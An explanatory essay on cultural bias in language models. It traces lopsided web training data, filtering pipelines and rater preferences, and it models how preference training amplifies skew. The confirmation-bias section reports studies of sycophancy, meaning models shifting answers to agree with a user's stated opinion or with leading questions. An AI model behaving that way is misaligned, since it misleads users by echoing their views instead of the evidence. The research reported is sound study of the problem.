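# Unrepresentative Training Data and Confirmation Bias as Sources of Cultural Bias in AI

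## The claim, its terms, and how a language model is trained

Cultural bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic tilt in a system's answers, knowledge or defaults towards some cultures, relative to a stated standard. A chatbot is biased in this way if it can describe English wedding customs in detail but Ethiopian ones hardly at all, or if it suggests toast and eggs to everyone who asks what to eat for breakfast. Researchers have looked for this bias mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject. Almost all the reviewed studies that compared regions or languages concluded that the models handled Western culture or English better.

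The usual explanation starts from the training material. AI systems learn from text, images and human ratings in which some cultures appear far more often than others. Many people add that some form of confirmation bias then makes the system repeat established patterns and miss whatever is new or seldom written down. In full, the explanation is a chain of four links:

1. The training data over-represent some cultures.
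2. The model learns that imbalance.
3. Later training, or use by people, strengthens the imbalance.
4. The finished system then resists new understandings and those that only a minority holds.

Each link needs its own evidence. A count of web pages can establish that the data are lopsided, but not what a model learned from them. A test of a finished chatbot can reveal a tilt without showing whether it came from the web text, the raters, or something other than the quantity of data. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites work on Arabic in which models favoured Western names and things, partly because of how the software splits words into pieces, combined with how often those words occur. To show that a step strengthens a tilt, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after it. Resistance needs a separate test, because a model with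 a heavy tilt may still change its answer as soon as a user adds one sentence of context. In that case, the last link fails even though the other three hold.

### Value lock

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known early statement of this worry, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints because unequal internet access, hostile websites and developers' filters all reduce the amount of text from marginalized people. Social movements keep changing language and norms, but a trained model stays the same, so technology that relies on such models may keep older, less inclusive understandings in place. They called this "value-lock".

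To support the second half of the argument, they point out that as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to write up earlier incidents. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would lack this coverage. Movements that journalists ignore leave little text behind, so even a recent copy would miss them. This is a good reason to expect value lock, but Bender and colleagues did not train models on older and newer text and compare their answers.

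Bender and colleagues also argued that even large companies could probably not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes of this kind. That premise is now dated. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six new models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which had released K2-V2 in 2025. The team trained four of the six from scratch on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But frequent retraining helps only if the new text reflects the new understanding. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote or rewrote them, and such text could pass older understandings from one generation of models to the next. Bender and colleagues allowed that lighter retraining might also work if somebody took care to find suitable text and check the result.

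### How training turns text into answers

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Suppose a sentence in the corpus begins "For breakfast we had". The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable in future. The program repeats this process across the whole corpus.

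An invented example shows why this procedure tends to copy the proportions of the text. Suppose the phrase occurs 100 times, followed by "eggs" 60 times, "toast" 30 times and "idli", a steamed rice cake from southern India, 10 times. For each occurrence, the program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives eggs 0.6, toast 0.3 and idli 0.1, their exact shares in the corpus. Real models only approximate these shares because they also draw on similar sentences elsewhere. They also respond to everything before the gap, so "In Chennai, for breakfast we had" should make idli far more likely. The imbalance should therefore be clearest when the prompt does not specify a place. The output also depends on how the software picks a word from the probabilities. If it always picks the most probable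 word, it will produce "eggs" every time, even though "eggs" follows the phrase only 60 per cent of the time in the text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but does not yet answer questions usefully. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given the breakfast sentence, for example, a base model may continue it as a holiday diary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and, soon afterwards, a convention on new varieties of plants.

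Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the base model further on example requests paired with good answers. One pair might consist of the request "Suggest a quick breakfast" and three sentences about porridge. The model mainly learns to respond to a request with an answer of a certain length and tone, but it also learns from what the answers say. If the people who write the examples all eat porridge, the model becomes slightly more likely to suggest it, in addition to any influence from the web text.

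In the standard account, preference training comes next. People, or AI models acting as raters, see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the classic version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Taste in breakfast is one such preference. Raters who grew up on toast may find an answer about toast more natural than an equally good one about idli, and the procedure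 cannot distinguish that reaction from a judgement of quality. Whether raters actually bias models in this way has to be tested by experiment.

An instruction-tuned model is one that has gone through supervised fine-tuning and usually preference training. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using one of these rather than a base model. A cultural bias in a chatbot's answers may therefore come from any stage of training.

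The standard account also leaves out a good deal of current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correctness matters and a checker can confirm it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from this kind of training, developers who work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) often skip preference training. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. A verifier scored each one's results, and the team then merged the five and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The team did briefly train its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models on preference pairs, but it did so to stop them repeating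 themselves in loops, and the pairs came from the models' own looping output. Findings about human raters and culture do not necessarily apply to models trained in these ways. But a verifier also gives little direct guidance on cultural matters, such as what to eat for breakfast, because no program can check which answer is right.

### What "representative" data would be

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word "representativeness" through more than a century of use and finds that it has no single precise meaning. This matters because representative data seem to be the remedy for lopsided data, yet a corpus can be representative in one sense and very unrepresentative in another.

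"Representative" is commonly used to mean typical. Chasalow and Levy's example is *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took for a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a town as representative as possible of American life, but they also wanted one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. When they reported what schoolchildren thought of the statement that the white race was the best on earth, they left out Black pupils' answers. Their typical town had become a picture of what the Lynds thought America properly was. The same thing can happen when one "ordinary" breakfast is used to represent a whole country.

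Statisticians more often mean a proportional match. Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. Data have proportional representativeness when each group's share of the data matches its share of a named target population. The target must be named because the same corpus can match one population but not another.

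Coverage is a separate requirement, met when every relevant group or practice appears in a corpus often enough for a model to learn it, whatever its share. Chasalow and Levy cite the idea of a "user-representative" dataset, in which every subgroup of users appears equally often. To build one, a developer may have to over-sample small groups and deliberately give up a proportional match.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman offered a way round this conflict in 1934 by applying the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A sample may then be badly out of proportion, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and corrects for it. For example, a poll might interview 500 members of a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the country, and 500 people from the other 95 per cent. This provides enough interviews to draw reliable conclusions about the minority,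 and the pollster can still estimate the national average by letting the minority's answers count for 5 per cent of the total. Web text does not permit this correction, because nobody knows the chance that a given person's words end up in a crawl of the internet. For someone who has never written anything online, that chance is close to zero, and no weighting can recover what they would have said.

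These senses can conflict. A corpus that matches the web page for page is a perfect miniature of the web, but it does not match the world's speakers, because people differ enormously in how much they publish. Suppose a developer rebuilds it so that each community's share of the corpus equals its share of humanity. A community of 8,000 people is one millionth of a world of 8 billion, so in a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's it would get 22 million tokens. That is a couple of hundred books at most, on every subject from law to football, with perhaps a few pages about what the community eats for breakfast. The model might still learn next to nothing about how these people live, even though the corpus matches the world's population exactly. Chasalow and Levy note more generally that small groups can get worse results from a model even when the sample includes them in proportion.

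Adding missing knowledge to a model does not necessarily correct its skewed defaults. Over-sampling the community would teach the model more about it, but might also lead the model to bring up the community's customs unprompted more often than their place in the world warrants.

Data that were representative when collected may also stop being so over time. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Activists replied that figures from a population just out of slavery could not represent its future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. Chasalow and Levy draw this empirical point from the dispute, along with a moral one. They argue that people may reasonably object to letting even accurate data decide what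 comes next, which is the same objection that the idea of value lock raises about language models.

### Three things called confirmation bias

"Confirmation bias" enters the discussion under at least three meanings, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Psychologists use the term for a habit of human thought. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, take their definition from the psychologist Raymond Nickerson: a systematic tendency to favour information that supports the views one already has and to dismiss or undervalue what conflicts with them. The part of this that matters most for discovery is confirmatory testing, in which a person seeks evidence that fits a hypothesis rather than evidence that could refute it. A visitor who suspects that everyone in a town eats toast in the morning, and who checks by asking only the customers of a toast shop, is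 testing in this way. (The classic laboratory version is Peter Wason's task of guessing a rule about numbers.)

In machine learning, "confirmation bias" can also mean self-training confirmation bias, an error that arises during training. Developers sometimes let a model label new examples and then train it on those labels. Suppose an image classifier mistakes idli for dumplings. It labels the idli in a thousand new photographs as dumplings, is trained on those labels as if they were correct, and then makes the same mistake with more confidence. This can happen without a user or a hypothesis.

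The third phenomenon is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. Kim and Torr illustrate a related problem, the leading question, with monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that scientists generally agree is safe. A model is more likely to dwell on the alleged harms when a user asks which health risks science has proved than when the user asks neutrally what the evidence shows.

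*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly a user's stated opinion sways a model's answers. Six models each received 160 prompts on ten topics, ten times each. In half of the prompts, the user stated an opinion and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Every question phrased to match the opinion was paired with one phrased to contradict it, so a model that ignored the opinion would agree with the user about half the time. Agreement ranged from 43 to 56 per cent across topics and was reliably above half for four of the ten. Only two models, Qwen 2.5 (56 per cent) and GPT-5 Nano (54 per cent), agreed reliably more than half the time. Direct instructions to support or challenge the opinion had a much larger effect, and models followed them in 63 to 84 per cent of cases, but following an instruction is different from flattering a user. The experiment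 forced short answers in single exchanges, so it may understate the effect of a stated opinion in a long and friendly conversation.

None of the three requires a model to hold beliefs as people do. Confirmatory testing is a pattern in the choice of tests, and an observer can count how many of a model's proposed tests could have refuted its hypothesis without settling what, if anything, the model thinks. Self-training bias is a matter of wrong labels and repeated adjustment. As for sycophancy, Adas and colleagues write that the term refers "not to models holding beliefs" but to answers that follow the cues in a prompt. Kim and Torr put this mathematically. Write *x* for the prompt, *z* for the answer and θ for an unobserved factor, such as the way of reading the question that happens to prevail. The probability of an answer is then

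P(*z* | *x*) = ∫ P(*z* | *x*, θ) P(θ | *x*) dθ,

an average over the possible readings, each weighted by how strongly the prompt calls it up. A leading question changes the weights P(θ | *x*), so the answer changes while the model's parameters stay exactly as they were. Kim and Torr offer this as an abstraction and do not suppose that anyone could list the readings one by one.

The distinction matters for the four-link claim because the three mechanisms do not all shift answers in the same direction. Self-training reinforces the model's existing errors. Sycophancy moves the answer towards the user's view, and if that is a minority view, away from the majority pattern in the data. It can strengthen a dominant culture only to the extent that most users come from that culture or phrase their questions in its terms.

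### Stand-ins for culture

A bias exists only relative to a standard, and setting a cultural standard requires deciding where one culture ends and the next begins. None of the 90 papers in the review by Adilazuarda and colleagues defines culture explicitly. Instead, researchers choose a proxy for culture that they can count. Of the papers, 37 used geographical region, 35 used language, and 17 used both together. Researchers also have to choose what to compare across those groups, such as food, kinship terms or moral values.

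Country borders are the most common way to divide cultures, according to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026). They are convenient because surveys and statistics come by country, but they hide most of the variation. NC State reported on a study of work-related values in which about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 16.6 per cent of the variation in individualism and 20.8 per cent in power distance, roughly the acceptance of unequal power. Cuisine or religion may follow borders more closely than attitudes to work do. Even so, a model that matches a country's average may match few of its people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) partly accounts for this variation by sorting ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups with an index of ethnic diversity, but such an index leaves out class, age and the difference between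 town and village. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that researchers' categories tend to follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, gets little attention.

Language is a poor guide to culture, although it has the advantage that every prompt is written in one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who have different clinical norms, resources and ideas about health. Developers can also mistake a model's fluency in a language for an understanding of its speakers' culture. Bagheri Nezhad, who reviewed more than 50 papers, concludes that a model can be fluent in many languages and still mishandle local norms.

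Many studies compare a model's values directly with people's, usually using the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys repeated over several decades. Researchers put the survey's questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from those of a country's residents. This method produces numbers for many countries at once, but it captures only the parts of culture the questionnaire asks about, and it records what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they do. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, object that survey averages make groups look more coherent than they are and hide disagreements within them. The question format also matters. Bagheri Nezhad cites work in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions about a model than multiple-choice ones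 did.

The WVS covers many countries, but much of the rest of what psychologists know about people comes from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples. Similar populations write much of the text online. A researcher who compares a model with an "average human" from such samples can mistake a Western tilt in the model for normal human behaviour, because the samples tilt the same way.

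The remaining proxy is practices, such as what people eat, how they marry, and which days they celebrate. A test of practices can have right and wrong answers that local people check, so it is more concrete than a values survey. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that most treat culture either as facts to recall or as attitudes to survey. Few test how people use a custom in a particular situation or how its meaning changes depending on who is present. A fact test can also miss bias in a model's defaults. A model may correctly answer that idli is a common breakfast in Chennai but then suggest toast to a user there who has not mentioned the city.

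## Audits of what the training data contain

Researchers can check whether training data over-represent some cultures without testing a model, because much of the source material is public. A large part of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl says its data are a primary training source for many large language models, usually after other organisations have filtered them. It also acknowledges that the data have always been biased towards English, which makes them hard to use for smaller linguistic communities.

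### Shares of the web and shares of the world's speakers

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages with the number of people who speak each as a first or additional language and its share of the pages in a 2026 Common Crawl release. The table below shows six of them. The third column gives each language's speakers as a share of a world population of 8 billion. The last column divides the page share by the speaker share, so a language with equal shares would score 1.

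| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of Common Crawl pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 19% | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| German | 135 | 1.7% | 5.98% | 3.5 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 14% | 4.99% | 0.36 |
| Spanish | 560 | 7.0% | 4.66% | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.6% | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.01 |

English has by far the most pages, but German is more over-represented relative to its number of speakers, and Czech even more so. Czech has about 10 million speakers and 1.15 per cent of the pages, a larger share than Arabic, which has 370 million speakers. English has fewer pages per speaker partly because its 1.5 billion speakers include everyone who learned it as a second language. The data therefore over-represent the languages of rich countries in general, of which English is the largest.

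In the World Bank's *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Other languages of high-income countries also have substantial datasets, but languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have a significant shortage of data. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* adds that even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have this shortage. One likely reason is the cost of internet access. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 per cent of an average person's total budget, and in 2023 less than 5 per cent of the population used basic digital services such as email and web search.

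The exact shares depend on what is counted. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5 per cent in mid-August 2026. But OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15 per cent of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, so any count that gives each site a single language misses many of the others. Common Crawl uses a program that recognises 160 languages and records only the main language of each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that the program probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet, so this cannot explain its figure, which they attribute to the Philippine internet being largely in English.

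When a corpus is measured in tokens, each language's share also depends on how software splits the text. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, note that when OpenAI changed its method of splitting text for GPT-4o, a sample of Hindi shrank from 90 tokens to 31, while English shrank only slightly. Such a change could cut Hindi's measured share of a corpus by more than half even if the text stayed the same.

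None of these uncertainties is large enough to reverse the overall pattern. Even a large error in either the page count or the number of speakers would not eliminate a hundredfold shortfall like Tagalog's.

### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Before training on a web crawl, developers usually process it in a series of automatic steps, any of which may remove some people's writing more than others'. Two widely used open collections made this way are FineWeb, which contains about 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 other languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2* how they built the second collection from almost 100 Common Crawl releases.

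An early step is language detection, in which a small program uses the sequences of letters in each document to assign a language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. About 40 per cent of the documents scored at least 0.65 for English, the threshold for FineWeb. The other 60 per cent became the raw material for FineWeb2. If the program has no label for a language, the pipeline either discards the text or files it under a different language. The detector that Penedo and colleagues chose recognises 1,880 languages, many more than the usual alternatives. People speak over 7,000, so more than 5,000 languages have no label, although many of these have little written text.

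Developers must also decide how confident the program has to be about a document's language before they keep the document. A single threshold for every language discards more text in languages with a close relative, because the program gives lower confidence scores when two languages are similar. Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. If a language had a median of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the pipeline would drop every document that scored below 0.65.

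To check these thresholds, they trained small models on the remaining text and compared their scores on standard tests. For Swahili, the best threshold was around 0.3, which removed almost 65 per cent of the documents labelled as Swahili. Much of the discarded text may have been mislabelled or garbled, but posts that mix Swahili with English would probably score low too, and the test scores cannot show how much of the discarded text was really Swahili. Developers can test the detectors with Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a set of web text in 109 languages made with language community groups.

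Deduplication removes near-copies. The program compares runs of five words, groups documents that overlap heavily and keeps one from each group. Penedo and colleagues found that this helped models in some languages much more than in others. The benefit had no clear relation to how much text a language had, so their results give no reason to think that deduplication systematically harms languages with little text. But a news story that 500 sites reprinted now appears only once, so the corpus no longer reflects how widely it circulated. Penedo and colleagues later put some of the repetition back, using the number of copies and signs of quality to decide which documents to repeat.

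The simpler of the two forms of quality filtering applies fixed rules. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the full sequence used for FineWeb, which drops a document if, among other things, at most 12 per cent of its lines end with punctuation or at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules remove menus and lists of links, but they could also remove song lyrics or a conversation in short messages. Rules designed for one language also work badly in others. Thai, for instance, seldom uses full stops, so Penedo and colleagues adjusted their rules to statistics from each language.

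The other form uses a model to score quality. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes 16 automated filters. Some use a small classifier to predict how closely a page resembles a source that developers consider good, and others use a large language model to assess the page. Such filters can remove most of a corpus. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value, keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, less than 9 per cent. Its classifier was trained on ratings generated by Llama 3, a language model, so those ratings influence which pages are used to train later models on FineWeb-Edu.

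Which writing passes a quality filter depends on the examples used to define quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites early evidence from Gururangan and colleagues (2022) that filters trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked to by Reddit users, tended to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also cites Lucy and colleagues (2024), who found that quality filters often exclude particular communities and topics. The 2022 result does not necessarily apply to FineWeb-Edu, which uses a different standard of quality, but its preference for text that resembles a school lesson could plausibly favour people with more schooling.

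The last step is the choice of sources, which matters most where there is little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb2 comes from state media. The share is only 1.0 per cent for Russian and 0.2 per cent for Chinese, because those languages have many other pages. For Uyghur it is 17.8 per cent, and more than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets. The shares for Turkmen (8.3 per cent) and Belarusian (7.8 per cent) are also high. Māori's share, 6.8 per cent, is similar to Khmer's, but all of the Māori share comes from independent public broadcasters. Gaps in the crawl and earlier filters may account for some of these differences. Adding more Uyghur pages would improve that language's coverage, but if they came from the same outlets, a model would mostly learn more of what a government wanted to publish.

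Together, the two finished collections have a much higher share of English documents than the crawl they came from. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) reports that they contain 30.9 billion documents. About 5 billion of these are in FineWeb2, so roughly five documents in six are English, compared with two in five before cleaning. The filters may not have caused most of this change. The developers built the two collections separately, and if they removed repeated pages more thoroughly from one than from the other, that alone could produce a large gap. Still, a developer who trains on all of both collections gets this mixture.

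### From languages to places

The share of each language in a dataset doesn't show where the writers live or what they write about. For example, much of the writing about Filipino life on the Philippine web is in English, and a language count attributes none of it to the Philippines. Language counts also group British, Nigerian and American English together. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) looks for a structural bias towards American English in six corpora, which range from unpublished novels to filtered web pages.

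Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to label the documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by region. Their program uses only clues in each document's web address, such as a national ending (.de or .in) or a regional code. It found a region for only 25.61 per cent of the documents. Common Crawl has the same difficulty with its geographic statistics, because addresses ending in .com or .net could belong to sites anywhere.

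Even the labels that the program did assign are weak evidence of where a page comes from. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic, on a .com address, delivered by a French hosting network, which could be linked to either country. They compared samples of their labels with the region that a page declares in its code and the country where its server is located. Their most confident labels matched the declared region 41.4 per cent of the time and the server's country 21.9 per cent of the time. They do not treat either signal as the truth, and they advise against reading a label as the location or culture of an author.

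They also sorted the documents' topics into 14 cultural categories, separately for each combination of language and region. They analysed topics only for combinations with at least 500 documents of reasonable quality. This part of the audit therefore leaves out the communities with the least text, whose coverage is most in doubt.

### Pictures

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and auditors usually study the captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) applies this method to five large collections, including captions from Reddit, Wikipedia and the wider web. It counts references to countries in the captions and accompanying text, and calculates each country's share of the records that identify one. This measures which places people name, not where the photographs or photographers come from. A tourist's photograph captioned "Sunset in Kenya" counts towards Kenya's share, but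 a Nairobi resident's picture captioned "my street this morning" is left out of the calculation.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), another caption audit, cites earlier findings that existing datasets over-represent Western, English-speaking countries and that web images from African countries often reflect Western rather than local perspectives. A dataset could therefore contain many pictures of Kenya but mostly show what visitors chose to photograph. Software that finds place names in text also introduces errors because it misses many places and works best on formal writing, and few captions are formal.

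### The people behind the later stages

Web statistics describe only the pretraining data. The examples for supervised fine-tuning and the ratings for preference training come from much smaller groups of people, and outsiders know less about them.

One source of later training material is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts datasets that anyone can download. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected information on 554,300 of these datasets in December 2025. Among the text datasets with language labels, English-only data made up 57 per cent of the volume, whereas English accounts for 42 per cent of Common Crawl's pages and 18 per cent of the world's speakers. Multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30 per cent. The labels include 7,934 languages, but 96 per cent of those appear only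 in multilingual collections. English-only datasets also received 79 per cent of all downloads to date and 68 per cent of those in November 2025. Only 57,484 datasets had language labels, mostly supplied by the uploaders, so these shares could change if the rest were labelled. The shares also cover every kind of training data on the site, not just fine-tuning examples.

Wilson and colleagues also surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, one of the main centres for this kind of work. Of the respondents, 120 labelled data and 33 checked user preferences, a task close to preference rating. Seventy-nine had worked directly for a large technology company at some point, 51 of them for OpenAI. The most common pay was 200 to 300 US dollars a month, against a national average of 540. The respondents were recruited through a workers' collective's messaging channel, so they may not be typical even of Kenyan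 data workers. Still, their answers suggest that the influence of raters is more complicated than Western raters passing on Western taste. Someone in Nairobi who follows a company's written instructions may apply the company's preferences instead of their own. The survey covered working conditions and did not ask about instructions, so it does not show whose preferences enter the model.

Volunteers also rate models' answers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a public website where visitors try out models and compare their answers. English accounted for 76.3 per cent of the conversations, although it is the language of only an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8 per cent against an estimated 19.4, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. The sample shows that very few visitors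 judged answers in those languages, but it doesn't show visitors' nationalities, because some people who typed in English surely live elsewhere and speak other languages at home. People in poor countries also have fewer chances to influence models by using them. Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

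### What developers disclose

Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish about the training data of commercial models. The standard example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. As Kazemi and colleagues quote it, most of the model's pretraining data and alignment data (used in later training) was in English, and OpenAI had designed and tested its safety measures mostly "in English and with a US-centric point of view". This is useful evidence because it covers both stages and comes from the developer. But the statement gives no percentages and no breakdown by country or by the people who did the rating. The model is also now several generations old.

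Open projects provide much more detail. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual open model and names its pretraining datasets, along with the filters for consent, personal information and toxic language. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) gives the amounts of data, in which English educational web pages outweigh web pages in all other languages combined by about four to three. For some of those languages, the developers kept the third of documents that a quality filter rated highest. For the rest, where no such selection was available, they kept a random third, which avoided any bias the filter would have introduced. They also removed data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which respects the owners' wishes but leaves the corpus without whatever those sites covered best.

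Synthetic text makes even a full list of datasets harder to interpret. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. Because a model wrote this text, an auditor cannot look up the author's country. To trace the text's cultural content, an auditor would need to know which model wrote it, what instructions that model received and what data it was trained on.

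Even a complete inventory of the training data would not show how a model behaves. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely tracks a language's share of Common Crawl, but translation quality does not show whose customs a model treats as normal. Two developers could train on the same pages and still produce models with different defaults, because they repeated some sources more often or chose different examples for fine-tuning. The audits therefore support only the first step of the argument, that training data are unrepresentative, and they do so strongly for language and less precisely for place.

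## Mathematical models of how a skew grows

An ideally pretrained AI model would be exactly as skewed as its training text, so any greater skew must have another cause. Researchers have described several possible causes mathematically, so they can calculate how much each would amplify a skew and under what conditions. The equations cannot establish whether those conditions hold, so researchers must compare their assumptions with how developers train AI models and how people use them.

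### Raters who prefer familiar text

People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters bring these habits to preference training. They call the result typicality bias, and they write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*).

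The first term is the true quality of the answer. In the second, π_ref is the probability the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The coefficient α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt.

In its standard mathematical form, preference training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β, which the developer chooses, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities depart from the base model's. The best possible model, π_opt, then has a known form:

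π_opt(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

Zhang and colleagues substitute their reward into this formula. The noise term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

π_opt ∝ π_ref^γ · exp(*r*_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a user asks for a breakfast suggestion and four answers are equally good. The last factor is then the same for all four, so training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring gives 0.6² = 0.36 for eggs and 0.05² = 0.0025 for idli, and the four squares add up to 0.435. After rescaling, eggs rises from 60 to 83 per cent and idli falls from 5 to 0.6 per cent.

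| Answer | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 60% | 73% | 83% | 97% |
| Toast | 25% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Porridge | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.07% |
| Idli | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.005% |

A slight preference among raters for answers that seem normal is enough to cause this, even if no rater dislikes idli. At γ = 2, it changes the odds of eggs against idli from 12:1 to 144:1. A rare answer can keep its original odds if it is sufficiently better than the common ones. Idli's true reward would have to exceed that of eggs by α log 12, or about 2.5α. The distortion therefore matters most for questions on which no answer is better than another, which include many questions about taste and custom.

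To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 available pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

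They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five smaller base models to compare the answers in each pair. The preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check did not control for correctness, and the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The estimate α = 0.57 cannot be put straight into the breakfast example, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer and the estimate uses the average log-probability per token. If two answers are each 100 tokens long, a difference of 0.1 per token is a difference of 10 in total, so a bias of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only 0.0057 on the scale of the formula. With β at an illustrative 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives γ = 6.7. Using the converted figure gives about 1.06, which would raise the share of eggs only from 60 to 62 per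 cent. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it does not show how much the bias has narrowed a given chatbot's answers.

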